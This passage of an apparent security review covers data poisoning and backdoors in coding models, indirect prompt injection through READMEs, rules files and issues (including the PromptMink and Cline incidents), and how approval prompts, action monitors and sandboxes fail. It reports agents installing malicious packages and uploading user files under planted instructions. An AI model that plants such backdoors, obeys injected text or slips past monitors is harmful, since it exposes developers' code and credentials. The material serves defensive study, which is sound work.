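In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the *Ghostbusters* method reduced the share of invented packages from 21.2% to 2.6%, and the average score on programming tests rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%. In a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the invented share fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but so did the programming score, from 77.4% to 73.2%. The test prompts were new wordings of the 20 tasks used in training, so the results show that the improvement survives rewording but not how well it carries over to different tasks.

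The method also relies on PyPI to decide which names are real. If an attacker registers an invented name before training begins, the program will classify it as valid, and the training will make the model more likely to recommend the attacker's package. This should be rare, since about 1% of invented names gain an owner within six months, but a name reinforced this way would also pass an existence check.

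## Poisoned training data

An attacker can influence an assistant's suggestions by planting harmful examples in the model's training data. This attack, called data poisoning, has worked in many experiments, but nobody seems to have confirmed a deliberately hidden trigger in a coding assistant on the market. If one existed, developers might do little to stop it. In a lab study, professionals whose assistant wrote poisoned blocks of code kept the planted flaw in 33 of 40 cases.

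### How a model learns a planted habit

An attacker can put harmful examples in a public repository and inflate its apparent popularity, so that model developers are more likely to include it in their training data. An attacker can also download an open model, train it further on harmful examples and publish the result as an improved version.

During training, a model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training process adjusts it to make the real next fragment more likely. If an unusual feature always comes before an unsafe version of a function in the planted examples, these adjustments make the unsafe version more likely wherever that feature appears. Researchers call the feature a trigger and the hidden behaviour a backdoor. Harmless examples rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken the link.

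A trigger can be a rare string of characters that the attacker must get into the assistant's input, or something that occurs there naturally, such as the name of a code library. Some poisoning needs no special trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes models that suggest the planted flaw whenever a developer writes a certain kind of function.

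Ordinary tests may not reveal a backdoor because they seldom contain the trigger. If $t$ is the share of test prompts that contain it, the vulnerable share of the model's code in the test is

$$P(V) = t \times P(V \mid \text{trigger}) + (1 - t) \times P(V \mid \text{no trigger})$$

Suppose the model writes vulnerable code 90% of the time with the trigger and 10% of the time without it, and one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. The test would show a rate of 10.008% instead of 10%, a difference too small for any realistic benchmark to detect.

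### Early attacks on code completion

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) showed that a few specially written files in the training data could make code completion models suggest insecure code in situations the attacker chose. The attack could also target a single project or developer. The existing defences it tested were largely ineffective.

Searching the training data for harmful code can miss a poisoning attack, because the complete code need not appear there. Aghakhani and colleagues showed in *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) that a model can learn to fill in the missing part. Yan and colleagues say this attack is hard to trigger in practice. They report that a later one, CodeBreaker (2024), uses a language model to disguise vulnerable code without removing the flaw, and that the disguised code got past several static analysis tools, AI-based detectors and human inspection.

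These attacks mostly targeted fine-tuning, a later stage of training that uses relatively few examples. Pretraining, the first stage, uses far more text, so one might expect an attacker to need far more poisoned text to have any effect.

### The 250-document study

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that expectation in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made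 up 0.00016% of the text.

The poisoned data made the model produce random text, rather than insecure code, after the trigger phrase. The researchers could measure this without further training. A planted vulnerability has to look like normal code to get past a developer, who would notice random text immediately.

In smaller experiments that trained models to switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. More training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The figure of 250 therefore can't be used to estimate how many files it would take to make a coding assistant suggest vulnerable code.

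Getting 250 documents into a training set is harder than publishing them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of getting text in through a comment on an ordinary web page in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. When they replaced real comments with their own text in stored copies of such pages, the software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the replacements, and 5.5% of those passed the usual filters. Together, these rates give a 0.13% chance per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. An attacker could do that with automated posting. But the estimate assumes that the attacker can post wherever a comment section exists, and it doesn't cover code repositories, which have their own filters.

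### Harmful commands and vulnerable code

Two papers from 2026 test behaviour closer to what a developer would face. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models' pretraining data, then used clean data to train the models as coding agents. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily appear in a request from someone at that company. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server whenever such a path appeared.

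For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of the test requests. A request counted as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the chance in a single attempt may be much lower. For example, if every attempt had an 8% chance, 93% of requests would produce at least one success. With a rare string as the trigger, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, the success rate by the same measure was 10.5%.

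Tests without the trigger did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and almost never issued the harmful command.

The poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or about half a million documents, far more than 250. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in their smallest model to 92.7% in their largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted preferences for certain brands. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one about eleven times larger kept less than 15%. The two studies planted different behaviours and trained their models differently,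 so it is unclear which result would hold for a commercial assistant.

The agent in Hu and colleagues' experiment only had to reproduce one fixed command. They note that they did not test subtle vulnerabilities adapted to each project.

In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) poisoned a 32-billion-parameter model to write vulnerable code when the code around the cursor followed a chosen formatting style. Such styles are conventions for spacing and line breaks, and many projects enforce them automatically. When the style was present, the model left out proper input checks in 95% of cases. Its scores on two standard programming tests fell by less than 6%. However, the attack assumes that someone fine-tunes an open model on thousands of chosen examples and persuades developers to install it. The result is a good reason for caution about models from unknown publishers, but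 it doesn't show that poisoned files scattered across the web could do the same to a major company's assistant.

### Signs of poisoning in deployed assistants

The closest thing to a confirmed case occurred in November 2024, when someone asked ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency on a particular trading site. The site had no official service for programs to use, and ChatGPT's code used a fraudulent one, sending it the private key to the user's wallet. After several rounds of debugging, the user ran the script and lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scammers had spread documentation for their service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers trust.

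To find out whether this was an isolated case, Chen and colleagues had language models turn the text of known scam sites into normal-sounding programming requests. They gave these requests to four models from 2024 that had no search tool, so any scam address had to come from the request or from training. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained an address that at least one of three detection services flagged as malicious.

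They then selected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to a malicious address, and tried them on seven models from 2025. The share of requests that produced malicious code ranged from 12.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 47.3% (DeepSeek V3.1). Because these requests were chosen as hard cases, developers should not expect rates this high. A quarter of the requests named a scam site, which could have prompted the answer, but the range was almost the same for the rest, from 13.8% to 48.8%.

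Attackers' material has reached the training data of widely used models, and at least one user has lost money after running code that pointed to a scam service. Whether this counts as data poisoning depends on intent. The scammers may have written their documentation to deceive people and affected AI models only by accident. There is no sign of a hidden trigger.

Others are openly trying to poison models. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* describes a campaign that asks website owners to direct AI companies' web crawlers toward code that contains subtle logic errors. The campaign aims to make AI models worse, not to break into anyone's software, and offering bad data doesn't prove that any model has learned from it.

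The lack of a confirmed backdoor is only weak evidence that none exists. Outsiders can't inspect most commercial training data, a well-chosen trigger rarely appears in tests, and a planted vulnerability can look exactly like the accidental ones assistants already suggest.

### Professionals with a poisoned assistant

An attacker also needs developers to accept the code. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) studies this with a survey and a lab experiment.

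The survey had 238 respondents, 89.5% of them students, though most had done some paid programming. It distinguished completion tools from generation tools, which write a whole block of code from a description. About half of respondents (50.8%) trusted suggestions from completion tools often or always, compared with 12.2% for generation tools. When they gave reasons for trusting or distrusting a tool, nearly all talked about whether the code worked, and only three mentioned security. In a follow-up by email, 91.9% of those who replied had not heard of poisoning attacks.

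The experiment involved 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' experience. Twelve of them worked mainly in security. Ten developers got a poisoned completion tool, ten got a poisoned generation tool and ten got neither. All 30 could search the web. The tools worked inside a normal code editor, and none of the developers knew the tools were poisoned.

Each developer did three tasks in Python: encrypting social security numbers, looking up students in a database, and running a system command that finds a website's IP address. The poisoned model suggested an encryption key written into the program, a weak encryption mode, a query open to SQL injection, and a way of running the system command that lets attackers add their own commands. The table shows how many developers' programs had each flaw and, in brackets, how many of those flaws came from the poisoned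 suggestion.

| Flaw | No tool | Completion | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) |
| Weak encryption mode | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) |
| Command injection | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) |
| All four | 16 of 38 (42%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |

(One developer without a tool did not finish the encryption task.)

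On the database task, nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote a query open to SQL injection, so the poisoned tools could hardly have made the results worse. On the system command task, eight of the ten developers without a tool wrote safe code, though most didn't know why it was safe. They had used a Python function that is safe by default and never considered the dangerous option that the poisoned model suggested.

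#### Why generation did more harm than completion

Developers used the two kinds of tool at different points in their work. A completion tool can suggest little when the file is empty, so most developers in that group began by searching the web. Five of the ten copied code from web pages, which left the tool nothing to complete. Three others retyped what they found, but they already knew what they wanted to write and often ignored the suggestions.

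Developers with the generation tool usually started by typing a short request, such as one for AES encryption (a standard method), and received a complete block of code with the flaw already in it. Most skimmed the logic, checked that the output was right and submitted the code with few changes. Four of them said they were not confident they understood it. Because the developers rarely looked elsewhere, they never saw a safer example for comparison.

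Code completion could still do harm when a developer was stuck. One developer had chosen a safe encryption mode but got an unrelated error. While resolving it with the tool's help, the developer accepted a weak mode, and later accepted a fixed encryption key after an error about key length.

These habits are at odds with the survey, in which people trusted generation less, though the respondents and the lab participants were different people.

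#### Who resisted

Only three of the ten developers with the generation tool avoided any of the planted flaws. One did not use the tool for the system command task and changed the weak encryption mode in another. One rejected most of the suggestions, doubting that they would work rather than that they were secure. The third, a security specialist, corrected the database query and filtered the input to the system command, but got errors when trying to generate a random key and accepted the fixed key instead.

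Security specialists did no better overall. None of the eight who had a tool used a secure key. When asked afterwards, most knew about the risks but said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. Bappy and colleagues found the same gap between knowing and doing among developers using an agent.

#### How much the experiment shows

Oh and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the groups (p < 0.0005). But their statistic matches a calculation that treats all 118 results in the table as independent, although each developer contributed up to four. This makes the result look more certain than it is. Even by the same method, the difference between completion and no tool could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11). The advantage of completion over generation is much larger. Developers kept 13 planted flaws with completion and 33 with generation.

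Those two numbers are not quite acceptance rates, because developers who pasted code from the web may never have seen the completion tool's poisoned suggestions. The experiment also had no group with a clean assistant, so it can't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of having an assistant. Its model was small and is now very old. A current assistant would write more convincing code and probably do more of the work.

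A smaller, more recent study found similar results for a different kind of attack. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) planted vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's answers through a hijacked account setting or a malicious browser extension, without changing the model. The 21 participants, mostly graduate students with security training, each did two tasks. Both planted flaws ended up in the code of 7 of the 8 people in the account group and 10 of the 13 in the browser group. Only two people reported anything odd, and neither suspected an attack.

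Participants who said they more often considered that an AI answer might be malicious missed fewer flaws (p = 0.04). Ryu and colleagues compared nine factors, so this result could easily be a coincidence.

### Defences

The most direct defence is to keep poison out of the training data. Model developers can favour sources they know and give less weight to anonymous web text, but they can't do without the web, which supplies 97% of the documents available for one large open training collection, according to Graf and colleagues. Trusted platforms aren't safe either, as the scammers' pages on GitHub and Stack Exchange show.

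Filters remove a lot of poisoned text, but mostly because they remove a lot of all text. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of the planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of real ones. Checking documents by hand is practically impossible at this scale, as Zhang and colleagues point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), and rules that search for known patterns miss many cases. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, plain documents that stated the harmful rule worked much better than sample conversations, which would have been easier to spot.

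If a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, a filter has to catch nearly every poisoned document. An attacker who needs 250 documents and publishes 10,000 will succeed against a filter that catches 97%, because 300 get through.

Later training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors. It weakened some, but most of the effect in Hu and colleagues' largest model remained after three further training stages.

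Someone who receives a finished model can test it for poisoning. Yan and colleagues' tool, CodeScan, gives the model many harmless prompts for one kind of task and looks for a vulnerable structure that recurs in different wording. It needs no access to the training data or the trigger. On 117 models, it was right more than 97% of the time. But whoever runs it must name the kinds of vulnerability to look for, and it would miss a backdoor that used any other kind. The researchers tested only three kinds of vulnerability and four known attacks.

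None of these studies tested comparing several models' answers as a defence. It should work best when only one model is poisoned, such as an altered copy from an unknown publisher, because an unrelated model is unlikely to repeat the planted flaw. It should work less well against poison on the public web, because many companies collect training data there. Each of the 1,377 requests that Chen and colleagues selected had led each of four models, built by three companies, to produce a malicious address. Several models can also repeat the same bad coding practice without any of them being poisoned.

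Checking the output can catch harmful code regardless of how the model learned to produce it. For scam addresses, Chen and colleagues recommend comparing every address in the code with databases of known malicious sites before the user sees it. General-purpose safety filters are no substitute, since OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the malicious programs and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8%. Telling GPT-4o to search the web and check each address reduced its rate of malicious code from 50% to 29%. The databases are also incomplete, and the audit found 62 scam sites that one of the main lists had missed.

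For harmful commands, Hu and colleagues suggest isolating the agent and screening each action before it runs. Neither measure depends on recognising the trigger.

Assistants can also provide less finished code. In a conference talk, *ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2024), Oh and colleagues recommended that assistants offer an outline and the official documentation for security-sensitive functions, so that developers can't paste a complete answer without thinking. They did not test this approach, and it would remove much of the convenience that makes people use an assistant.

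Any scanner or reviewer that can detect an accidental SQL injection flaw can also detect the same flaw when it is planted. But an attacker can test the scanners in advance and plant only flaws they miss. Tran and colleagues report that their attack remained effective against static analysis, as CodeBreaker had.

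## Harmful instructions planted in files an assistant reads

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in files, web pages or messages that an assistant reads while it works, and the assistant follows them as if the developer had given them. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's training data. Current models resist most blatant attempts, but they are much worse at noticing a harmful step that looks like routine project setup. Developers usually approve such steps when asked.

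### From a file to an approved command

A language model receives one long text that combines the developer's request, the tool maker's instructions and the contents of any file the agent opens. Labels mark where each part came from, and training teaches the model to give the developer priority, but well-written instructions in a file can overcome this learned tendency.

Agents can't ignore all instructions in files, because many files exist to give instructions. A README explains how to install and run a project, and a rules file such as AGENTS.md tells coding agents how to work on it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls indirect prompt injection the primary threat to coding agents and lists places it can appear, including rules files, pull requests and a project's saved history. Web pages, the output of other programs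 and issues (bug reports and requests posted on a project's page) can also contain injected instructions.

Suppose a developer downloads the code for a recipe website and asks an agent to fix how the site displays dates. The agent opens the README. Below the installation steps, an outsider has added an instruction for AI tools to run the project's "prepare" script before changing anything. The agent treats this as a normal project rule and asks for permission to run `make prepare`. The developer approves because the command looks like part of the job. The request shows neither the README instruction nor the contents of the script. In this example, the script only creates an empty file on the desktop, but it could just as easily have copied the developer's passwords.

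Measured success rates depend heavily on the model and on how hard the attacker tries. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a study of 314 planted instructions in which up to 84% of attempts to run malicious commands succeeded against GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Newer models do much better on standard tests. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives a success rate of about 0.1% for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, rising to 5–6% when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt each time. The second figure is more relevant to a determined attacker, because anyone can post a hundred issues or publish a hundred projects.

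### Setup instructions that lead to the wrong package

The planted text doesn't have to address the AI. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested projects with harmless code but bad directions in their documentation. In their scenario, an attacker had edited only the README, the list of packages or a build file, so that anyone following the instructions would install the wrong package, use an untrusted registry or get a version with a known vulnerability.

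The tests covered nine pairings of a coding agent and a model. Each agent received the same request to read the project's files, install what the project needed and check that it worked, with no mention of security. A run counted as catching the attack if the agent avoided or reported the problem before installing anything. The table shows how many runs did so for six of the attacks.

| Agent and model | Misspelled name | Plausible variant of a name | Registry on the same machine | External registry | Registry hidden in package list | Vulnerable version |
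|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30/30 | 30/30 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/30 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 29/30 | 19/30 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 3/10 | 0/30 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 30/30 | 23/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30/30 | 30/30 | 1/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 0/30 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 30/30 | 25/30 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 30/30 | 29/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 1/10 | 0/30 |
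| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 30/30 | 29/30 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 6/10 | 0/30 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 30/30 | 30/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 2/10 | 0/30 |
| Cursor, automatic model choice | 29/30 | 2/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |

Agents almost always noticed an obviously misspelled package name. Most had more trouble with a plausible variant, such as a real name without its hyphen. They often didn't question where a package came from. Across the nine pairings, they missed the external registry in 60 of 90 runs and the hidden one in 65 of 90.

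The registry attacks exploit a common feature of Python's installer. A project can name an extra registry to search alongside PyPI, and many companies use this for their private packages. If both registries offer a package with the same name, the installer takes the higher version number. An attacker who controls the extra registry can therefore offer a familiar package with an absurdly high number and have the installer choose it. In the runs where Opus 4.8 refused the registry on the same machine, it first downloaded the package without installing it, read the code and found that it searched for passwords and keys. (That registry is a debatable test, as Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge, because developers often keep a local copy of a registry for good reasons.)

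The result depended on the agent as well as the model. On the same project with Opus 4.8, Claude Code caught the local registry in all 10 runs, while Copilot CLI caught it in 9 of 30 runs in a larger repeat. With Sonnet 4.6 and the external registry, Copilot CLI caught it in all 10 runs and Claude Code in none of 10. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before each command and the second to Copilot's security-minded built-in instructions. But the agents differ in many other ways, so swapping one for another can't confirm either explanation.

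All nine pairings refused to install an unrelated package when an error message from the project's code recommended it, although the same agents followed similar directions in a README or a package list. They evidently weigh where an instruction comes from, but they trust a project's own files too much. *Setup Complete* also cites Qu and colleagues, who found that openly malicious instructions never succeeded against well-defended agents, while the same harmful code hidden in documentation got through 11.6% to 33.5% of the time.

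#### Warnings after installation

The last column of the table covers ten popular packages, each pinned to a version with a published vulnerability. The agents installed the vulnerable version in all 270 runs. Opus 4.8 named the vulnerability in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI, but only after installing the package. In the other seven pairings of model and tool, the agent never mentioned it.

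A late warning is still somewhat useful here, because the flaw does nothing until an attacker exploits it in the running program, and the developer can change the version before release. With a malicious package, the warning can come too late. In the tests of wrong package names, agents installed the attacker's chosen package 91 times and gave a warning afterwards in 68 of those cases, by which time a real attacker could have stolen the developer's credentials.

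Sonnet 4.6 refused in 10 of 10 runs when told to check every version against known vulnerabilities and not to install a vulnerable one without warning, compared with 2 of 10 without that instruction. This test used one version of one package, so the size of the improvement may differ for others. The instruction also has to cover the specific problem. Telling the three Codex models to scrutinise package sources raised their detection of the hidden registry from 0% to as much as 93%, but they still installed the vulnerable version every time.

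A fixed check depends less on wording. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a small program that intercepts Python install commands and checks package names, sources and versions before anything runs. It covered 10 of the 11 attacks they targeted, and its name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages. However, they had designed it around those same attacks, and it can't detect installations whose command doesn't name a package.

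The study had no human comparison group, and a developer typing the commands might also have installed everything. It cites one comparison from real projects, by Singla and colleagues, who examined 117,062 changes to projects' packages. Agent-written pull requests chose a known-vulnerable version in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for human-written ones. Agents seem to be somewhat worse, but both rates are far below the 100% in the experiment, where the project's files specified the vulnerable version.

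### Attacks outside the laboratory

#### PromptMink

PromptMink is a malware campaign that seems to have used package documentation to attract coding agents. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes the campaign for the security company ReversingLabs, which counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months. The attackers published bait packages that offered real functions for cryptocurrency software, and boasted in the READMEs of how well the packages worked. The bait packages contained no malicious code themselves, but each depended on many well-known packages and a few malicious ones, which stole files likely to contain passwords and keys. When npm removed one malicious package in October 2025, the attackers published a replacement the same day and made the bait depend on it instead, so the bait kept its reputation.

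On 28 February 2026, a change to an automated trading program added one of these bait packages. The project's history lists Claude Opus as a co-author of the change. The program then ran the malicious code, which could give the attackers access to its users' cryptocurrency wallets. Separately, an AI agent posted on Moltbook, a discussion site for such agents, that another of its projects had used a function from the same package.

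Pezo concludes that the packages were better at deceiving coding agents than people. Two cases can't establish that, and a co-author label doesn't show whether the model or the person using it chose the package. The claim that the documentation targeted agents is inferred from its style and these two cases. ReversingLabs links the campaign to the North Korean group Famous Chollima, based on similarities with the group's earlier attacks.

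PromptMink only loosely fits the definition of prompt injection, because the documentation that agents read contained no instructions for them. It only had to make the package look like the best choice. A filter that searches for hidden commands would have found none, and an agent that read the bait package's code would have found nothing malicious. Later versions also hid the data-stealing code in compiled files, which language models can't easily read.

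#### Cline

Cline, which makes a widely used coding agent, began using another AI agent in December 2025 to sort the issues on its public GitHub page. The security researcher adnanthekhan explains in *Clinejection* that the system copied each issue's title directly into the agent's instructions and let the agent run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore give it orders by posting an issue. In tests on a copy of the project, the agent obeyed a planted title every time. An attacker could then tamper with files that Cline's release system reused and steal the access tokens for publishing new versions.

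Cline did not respond to the warning until the researcher made it public on 9 February 2026. It removed the sorting system that day and tried to cancel the exposed token, but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI assistant, on users' machines. Cline withdrew that version about eight hours later.

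Cline maintains that the release delivered no malicious code, but OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, classifies the package as malicious. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher at Endor Labs who judged the overall impact low. Nobody has confirmed how the intruder got the token, though adnanthekhan considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious route. An approval prompt could not have helped, because the agent ran unattended and the people who installed the bad version were accepting what looked like a normal update.

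In October 2026, the company Forever Security stopped a coding agent that was following instructions in an AGENTS.md file planted in the Downloads folder of a customer's machine. Trent (2026) relays the company's account in *The Downloads Folder as an Agent Kill Chain* and notes that websites can put files in that folder without the user noticing.

### The approval prompt

An approval prompt typically shows the command the agent proposes to run, but not why the agent chose it. The planted text that led to the command may be in a file the developer has never opened.

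Permission prompts also become less effective when they are frequent. In the study of paid testers that Anthropic commissioned, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Some of the decline may have occurred because people who reached 50 prompts were clicking faster from the start. But a decline is what one would expect when nearly every request is harmless. If a developer sees 50 prompts a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, they would see a dangerous one about every 200 working days and would be right to approve all the others without reading them.

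Users pay more attention when there is something to judge. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The rejections show that people read the plans, though a rejection may only mean that the developer preferred a different design.

Many developers turn permission prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched to a mode that skips permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. More experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting may be a sensible way to keep a task on course, but it is less useful against an attack, because one command can steal a password before the user steps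 in.

Some attacks take effect before the assistant asks whether the developer trusts a project's folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that allowed this. In one, the program read the project's settings at startup, and the settings could contain a command that ran immediately. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the developer's answer before processing the settings.

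*The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) summarises Manifold Security's September 2026 disclosure of eight flaws in seven coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. In each case, the settings of Git, the program that tracks a project's history, could specify a command that the agent then ran without asking. Heaton advises against pointing agents at projects that arrive as zip files or shared folders just to find out what they do.

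### Screening text and commands automatically

A program may screen actions better than people who approve nearly everything. Claude Code's automatic mode replaces most approval prompts with two checks. One scans files, web pages and command output for signs of planted instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent reads the text. The other judges each risky action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this second check receives the user's messages and the proposed commands but none of the text the agent has read, so a planted instruction can't influence it directly. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to a website, the check receives only the command to send them and the user's messages, which contain no such request.

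The developers also found that withholding tool output and the agent's own explanations made the check more accurate on a set of real cases in which agents had overstepped. But without this text, the check sometimes can't distinguish details the agent found in a file from details the agent made up.

The check's published error rates vary with the test. Its original version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's internal use. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In the later experiment with paid testers, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for people.

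Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection attacks, with ten attempts at each. None succeeded against three Claude models in automatic mode. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic review and 19.03% of the time with full access and no review. The attacks almost never worked on the latest Claude models even without automatic mode (0.09%), so the test provides little evidence of how much protection that mode adds. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, and the test used a browser connection built for the purpose, so the gap between the companies might be different in ordinary programming.

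Defences tend to look stronger than they are when tested against fixed attacks. The same eWeek article cites a January 2026 review of 78 studies, which found that attackers who adapt their text can get past many published defences.

### Sandboxes, network access and credentials

A sandbox restricts what an agent's commands can do, whoever or whatever prompted them. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files but write only inside the project, and blocks network access unless the developer allows it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs limits on both files and the network. An agent with free network access could send out private keys it had read, and one with free access to files could change the system to escape the restrictions. Zed, a code editor, now applies similar limits to its agent's commands by default. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes running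 commands automatically without network access as an alternative to asking the developer to approve each one.

Sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. This figure measures convenience, although fewer prompts could also help people take the remaining ones seriously. None of these companies reports how many attacks its sandbox stops. The argument for sandboxes is based mainly on how they work and on incidents where nothing else would have helped.

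In a February 2026 exercise inside Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee a normal-looking request to run a prompt containing a step that read the employee's cloud credentials and sent them to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions had come from the user, so a check for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of reach would have prevented the theft.

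Blocking an agent's network connections is hard because most useful work needs some of them. For example, an agent can't install a package without reaching a registry. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, since each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. Data could also leave through any connection the sandbox allows. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs. Outside researchers planted a file containing instructions and a key to their own Anthropic account, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload, as designed, because the destination was on its approved list. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry any key other than the session's own.

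A sandbox may also cover less than a developer assumes. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands, while its file tools and connections to other programs run directly on the machine. Putting the whole agent in a container or virtual machine (a simulated computer) covers those too, but a company's security software may then be unable to monitor the agent, as happened with Cowork.

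Limiting credentials reduces the damage when other defenses fail. Cowork keeps the user's passwords outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a temporary token that the company can cancel separately. By contrast, Cline's token for publishing nightly test versions could also publish the main product, so an attacker needed to steal only that less protected token. adnanthekhan recommended separate accounts for test releases and an issue-sorting agent that could read files but not run commands.

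None of these limits prevents an agent from writing harmful code into the project, because that is the one place it must be able to change. If a planted instruction tells the agent to remove a security check or add a malicious package to the project's list, the sandbox will allow it. The code will run outside the sandbox once a developer merges it.

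## Asking for security and warning about insecure suggestions

Asking for secure code is the easiest way to reduce vulnerable code, and one sentence can make a large difference. In a trial where developers had to store users' passwords, those told to do it securely averaged 4.0 out of 7 for security on their first attempt, compared with 1.3 for those who weren't. Asking the model for secure code also helps, mostly when the request names the protections the code should include. Warnings often fail because some developers still believe the code is safe after receiving one.

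### One sentence to the developer

A program should store each password as a hash, the output of a function that is practically impossible to reverse. If it stored passwords as readable text, anyone who stole the database could log in as any user. The function should be slow, so that a thief can't test billions of guesses, and it should mix in a random value called a salt, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. Ordinary tests don't reveal whether a program does any of this.

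Developers often neglected these steps before AI assistants existed. In a password study by Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), only 2 of 20 participants who had not been primed to think about security attempted a secure solution.

Yardim and colleagues gave a similar task to 80 freelance developers in 2024, when AI assistants were widely available. Each developer had to complete the registration feature of a Java web application and could use any source on the internet. The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of four groups. They gave one group no extra instruction, asked the second to use an AI tool of their choice, asked the third to "ensure that the user password is stored securely", and asked the fourth to do both.

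Submissions earned points for features such as hashing the passwords, salting them and using a slow hash function, and a score of 6 corresponded to industry practice. If a first submission left the passwords readable, the researchers asked the developer to store them securely and submit again.

| Instruction | Average first score | First score of 6 | Asked to revise | Average final score | Final score of 6 |
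|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 4 of 20 | 15 | 5.2 | 13 of 20 |
| Use AI | 0.3 | 0 of 20 | 17 | 3.4 | 7 of 20 |
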